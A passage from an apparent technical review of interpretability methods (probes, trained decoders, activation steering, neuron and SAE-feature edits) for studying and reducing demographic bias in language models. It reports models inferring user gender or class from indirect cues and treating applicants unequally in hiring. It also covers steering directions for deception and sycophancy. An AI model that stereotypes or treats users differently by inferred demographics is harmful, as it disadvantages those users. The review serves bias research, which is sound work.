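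Bouchaud and Ramaciotti extended this work to indirect cues in four models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Their probes for stated gender, race and class had an AUROC above 0.98 in the three largest models and above 0.92 in the smallest. They then had users mention only an occupation. In Qwen3 14B, the probe's gender readings correlated at 0.87 with the share of women in each occupation in US employment statistics. The class readings correlated less strongly with wages, from 0.40 in Qwen3 to 0.70 in GPT-OSS 20B.

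Moving the stream along the race direction shifted the models' guesses about a user's parents' country between Nigeria and France, and moving it along the gender direction shifted their guesses about the user's first name. These guesses are closely tied to race and gender themselves, so the results don't show that the directions influence advice.

The career experiment did measure advice, and it included GPT-5, whose weights are not public. GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". But when its stored notes on the user listed favourite sports associated with men, it recommended occupations stereotyped as male in 82.7% of cases. According to the paper's text, the rate was 62.5% for sports associated with women, a gap of about 20 points. The figure's caption suggests that 62.5% is instead the share of jobs stereotyped as female, which would make the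 gap about 45 points. Either gap would be large, but the experiment compared prompts without editing activations, so it doesn't establish that the gender direction caused the difference. GPT-OSS also showed stereotyping in this experiment and has open weights, so researchers could remove the gender direction in that model and see whether the gap closes.

### Decoders trained to describe the user

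A probe reads one attribute and needs labelled examples of it. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce trained a more general decoder in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. It is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, and it receives the original model's activations in place of ordinary text, together with a question such as what gender the model has inferred for the user.

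The correct answer to that question may differ from the truth about the user. If a model wrongly infers that a female user is male, it will treat her as a man, and a good decoder should answer "male". Choi and colleagues therefore compared the decoder's answers with the model's revealed belief, the attribute its replies imply. To find it, they asked the model to write a hypothetical Wikipedia infobox and obituary for the user, and had another language model judge which gender each implied. They kept only conversations in which the infobox and obituary implied the same gender.

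On real conversations from the PRISM dataset, the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matched the user's true gender in 61% of cases, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. That is a modest result, since guessing "male" or "female" at random would often be right. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief about the user's gender in 73% of cases, outperforming a linear probe trained on users' true genders. This result is more relevant to unequal treatment, but the decoder still misdescribed the model's assumption in more than a quarter of conversations.

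Direct questions worked much worse on the larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The model gave the true gender in 26% of cases when the answer was free-form and 6% when it was multiple choice, while the decoder identified it in 47%. Asking a model what it has inferred may therefore become less informative as models improve, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

The same study shows that changing what a decoder reads from a model doesn't always change the model's behaviour. To change the inferred gender, the researchers adjusted the activations in small steps until the decoder answered "male" instead of "female", and then checked the original model's replies. When the decoder read only layer 15, its answer changed readily, but the model's behaviour changed much less. Adjustments made with decoders that read the residual stream at every layer usually changed the behaviour too. One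 likely reason is that, at later tokens, the model can still retrieve the original information from layers that a single-layer edit leaves alone. The adjustments may also have changed the decoder's answer through quirks of the decoder, without altering anything the model uses.

In another experiment, Choi and colleagues used attribution scores to find neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that influenced which country the model inferred for the user. They selected 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea by hand. In one prompt, the user mentions starting each day with kimchi stew, and pushing the France neurons towards the extremes of their normal range made the model more likely to write "France" in the user's infobox.

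This is better evidence about user modelling than the race labels from clinical notes. The researchers changed activations only while the model processed the user's description, so the neurons could not directly raise the score of "France" when the model wrote it and could affect the answer only through attention. But the researchers reported no comparison with random neurons, and the strongest edits set each neuron's activation to 90% of a value that it exceeds about once in ten million tokens. Writing a country in an infobox is also very different from making a decision about a person.

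### Demographic directions in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested such decisions by asking models whether to interview job applicants. They added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups. These differences appeared in commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and in open-weight models, including Gemma 2 27B and Mistral 24B. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple anti-bias instruction could eliminate such differences, but it failed to do so in these more realistic prompts.

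For the models whose activations they could edit, they found directions associated with race and gender and applied affine concept editing. In its basic form, this operation replaces the stream's position along a direction with a fixed reference value $c$. If $\hat d$ has length 1, then

$$h \leftarrow h + (c - \hat d \cdot h)\,\hat d$$

For example, let $\hat d = (0.6, 0.8)$, $h = (2, 1)$ and $c = 0.5$. The position along $\hat d$ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the edit subtracts 1.5 times $\hat d$ and gives (1.1, −0.2). The new position is 0.66 − 0.16 = 0.5. A second applicant who starts at −1 also ends at 0.5, so later layers receive the same value along $\hat d$ for both. Adding a constant to both positions would have left the difference between them unchanged.

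The edit typically reduced the gaps to under 1%, and always to under 2.5%, while largely preserving the models' performance. The directions were found using a simple synthetic dataset, and they also transferred to prompts that looked quite different from the examples in it.

These results are the strongest evidence for any internal method on sensitive attributes, because the outcome is a decision about a person and the edit removes information instead of pushing the model in a new direction. They also provide evidence that the mediation study lacked, since if holding the stream's position along a direction constant closes the gap between groups, the gap probably depended on information along that direction.

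Hiring suits the method because an applicant's race and gender should rarely affect the decision. The same edit could do harm in a medical chatbot by removing information the model needs to choose the right haemoglobin cut-off. Steering may also work less well in other settings. *DSO*, a study by Apple researchers of models that process images and text, found that current steering methods worked poorly when the goal was equal outcomes across demographic groups. The researchers used reinforcement learning to optimise the steering instead.

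### Predicting whether steering will work

Methods that select neurons by comparing activations assume that a neuron is a good target if its activation differs greatly between two sets of examples. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, examined the corresponding assumption for directions. They computed one direction in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B for each of 50 behaviours, including punctuation habits, personality traits and imitations of Marie Curie. For each direction, they used five prompts that encouraged the behaviour and five that did not, with 20 questions per prompt.

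The separation between the two sets was not significantly correlated with how strongly the steered replies showed the behaviour (correlation −0.045). Bas and Novak describe the separation as a difference in activations in one place and as a difference in trait scores in another, so it is unclear which they tested. They also used the steered replies' raw scores rather than the improvement over normal replies, so a behaviour that the model often shows anyway would count as easy to steer. The result is a good reason not to choose a target by separation alone, but it doesn't show that separation is always uninformative.

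Steering and prompting suited different behaviours. The table shows average ratings out of 100 for how well the model's replies displayed the target behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

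Bas and Novak suggest that a direction can change how a model speaks but can't supply facts, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. This could also explain why using hallucination neurons didn't correct medical answers.

Steering also made replies much less relevant and coherent than prompting did. Steered replies scored 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88. These averages cover all trials and may include strengths well above the best one, because the researchers tried multipliers from 1 to 20. As strength increased, the behaviour usually peaked at a low or moderate level and then weakened, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. For a vegan persona, the only behaviour for which they reported this in detail, using more examples produced a direction that allowed stronger steering.

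### Steering a letter instead of a meaning

A direction may raise a benchmark score without controlling what its label describes. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) computed directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms, where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. It then kept each direction fixed and reassigned the letters. A direction that increases the model's preference for "expected" should now favour whichever letter has that meaning. If it still favours C, it partly represents the letter itself.

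They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the answer it was meant to replace. With the original letters, the average increase was 4.63. When the letters were reassigned so that A meant normal, B expected and C taboo, the measure still rose by 3.07 for the original letters but fell by 0.97 for the intended meanings. The letters had a larger effect than the meanings under all five reassignments.

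A component with 15.4% of the direction's squared length produced 96.3% of the effect on letters, and the remaining 84.6% produced 1.0%. Computing the direction at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, almost eliminated the effect. However, removing the letter component did not make the direction follow the meaning more closely.

This pattern had exceptions. Qwen followed the meaning more than the letters in the fullest version of the test, and so did the four models together on another set of moral judgements. But steering can also affect multiple-choice answers and open-ended replies differently. In Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B, a direction for refusal greatly increased the models' preference for the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but had no clear effect on how often they refused in free text. A direction for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user,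 made free text more sycophantic without raising the multiple-choice score.

Neuron edits should also be tested with the answer letters shuffled after the neurons are chosen, because researchers have often judged these edits by multiple-choice benchmarks. Shuffling would show whether an edit favours an unbiased answer or a particular letter. Martra and colleagues used BBQ, and Pan and colleagues selected neurons by their contribution to the words "Yes" and "No". A similar problem may affect *Shifting Perspectives*, in which Siddique, Khalid and colleagues computed eight directions for social biases from part of BBQ. The directions improved results by 12.8% on BBQ but only 1% on StereoSet. Answer format is one possible explanation for the gap, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

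### Features from sparse autoencoders

SAE features could in principle combine the advantages of neurons and directions. Each feature has its own activation, so it can be inactive on most texts, and its own direction in the stream, which doesn't have to match any neuron's output vector. But someone has to train the autoencoder first. The features' advantage over neurons is also smaller than researchers once thought, since Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of features.

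Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social and political bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Steering had little effect on two tests of knowledge within a limited range of strengths, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. Steering with a feature for balanced views reduced the overall BBQ bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%.

The features' labels were a poor guide to the effects of steering them. Strengthening a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs changed those answers by only 3.9 points. The labels came from the texts that activate the features, so they have the same weakness as neuron labels. *Steering Language Model Refusal* (2024)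 also found that steering a feature in the small model Phi-3 Mini reduced its performance on unrelated benchmarks.

### A plain instruction as the baseline

An instruction such as "Ignore the applicant's race and gender" takes almost no effort or compute and can be used on models with closed weights. An internal edit should therefore outperform such an instruction to be worth using, but few of the neuron studies compared the two.

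The results of comparing instructions with other methods depend on the task. In Bas and Novak's study, instructions were much better at eliciting personas and about as good for personality traits. Instructions failed in the realistic hiring prompts, and Siddique and colleagues report that their directions also reduced bias more than prompting did.

Prompts have side effects too. In the appendix to Anthropic's study, Durmus and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3 Sonnet short descriptions of political views. With prompts supporting abortion rights, the model chose anti-abortion answers about 13% of the time. A prompt generally opposed to abortion raised this to 83%, but a strongly opposed one raised it only to 68%. The abortion prompts also shifted the share of anti-immigration answers, which ranged from 16% to 51%. Steering a feature for anti-abortion views had moved the abortion answers by 50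 percentage points, so neither method was clearly stronger or more precise.

A fair prompting baseline should test several wordings of the instruction, because an internal edit can easily outperform a single weak one. It should also use the same realistic prompts as the edit. If Karvonen and Marks had tested instructions only on bare CVs, they might have concluded that no internal edit was necessary.

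### Which unit to choose

| Method | Access and cost | Precision | Main side effects | Evidence on sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Any model; almost free | Depends on wording and context | Shifts in related opinions | Works in simple hiring tests, fails in realistic ones |
| Direction | Open weights; contrast pairs and a few passes | Can cover a property spread over many neurons | Loss of relevance and coherence at high strength | Small gaps between groups in realistic hiring decisions |
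| A few neurons | Open weights; cheap to rank, slower to check | Can leave texts alone when the neurons are inactive | Changes to the neurons' other functions | Labels, pronouns, benchmark scores and inferred countries |
| SAE feature | Open weights and a trained autoencoder | Labels may not predict effects | Changes in unrelated biases | Multiple-choice tests of bias |
| Trained decoder | Open weights; fine-tuning on one or eight high-end GPUs | Can answer questions about many attributes | Little tested | Good reading; control mostly in synthetic prompts |

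A direction is usually a better starting point than a single neuron for changing how a model treats a group of users. It is no harder to compute from the same contrast pairs, and it worked better on decisions in the hiring study.

This argument counts only against using small sets of neurons. CANS, which adjusts every MLP neuron by its own factor, did better than adding a direction. It can use the selectivity of individual neurons without relying on any one of them.

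Single neurons are more useful for finding out how a behaviour arises. A direction can summarise what the residual stream contains at one layer, while attribution scores for neurons can show which parts of the network put it there. Single neurons may also suit properties such as whether a text is in French, for which a separate signal is more useful to the model.

Someone who only wants to fix a behaviour can start by testing several instructions in realistic prompts. If the gap between groups persists and the weights are available, they can next try holding the residual stream's position along the attribute's direction at a reference value wherever the attribute should have no influence. Finding and checking neurons takes more work, which is justified only if editing them reduces the gap by the same amount with less damage.
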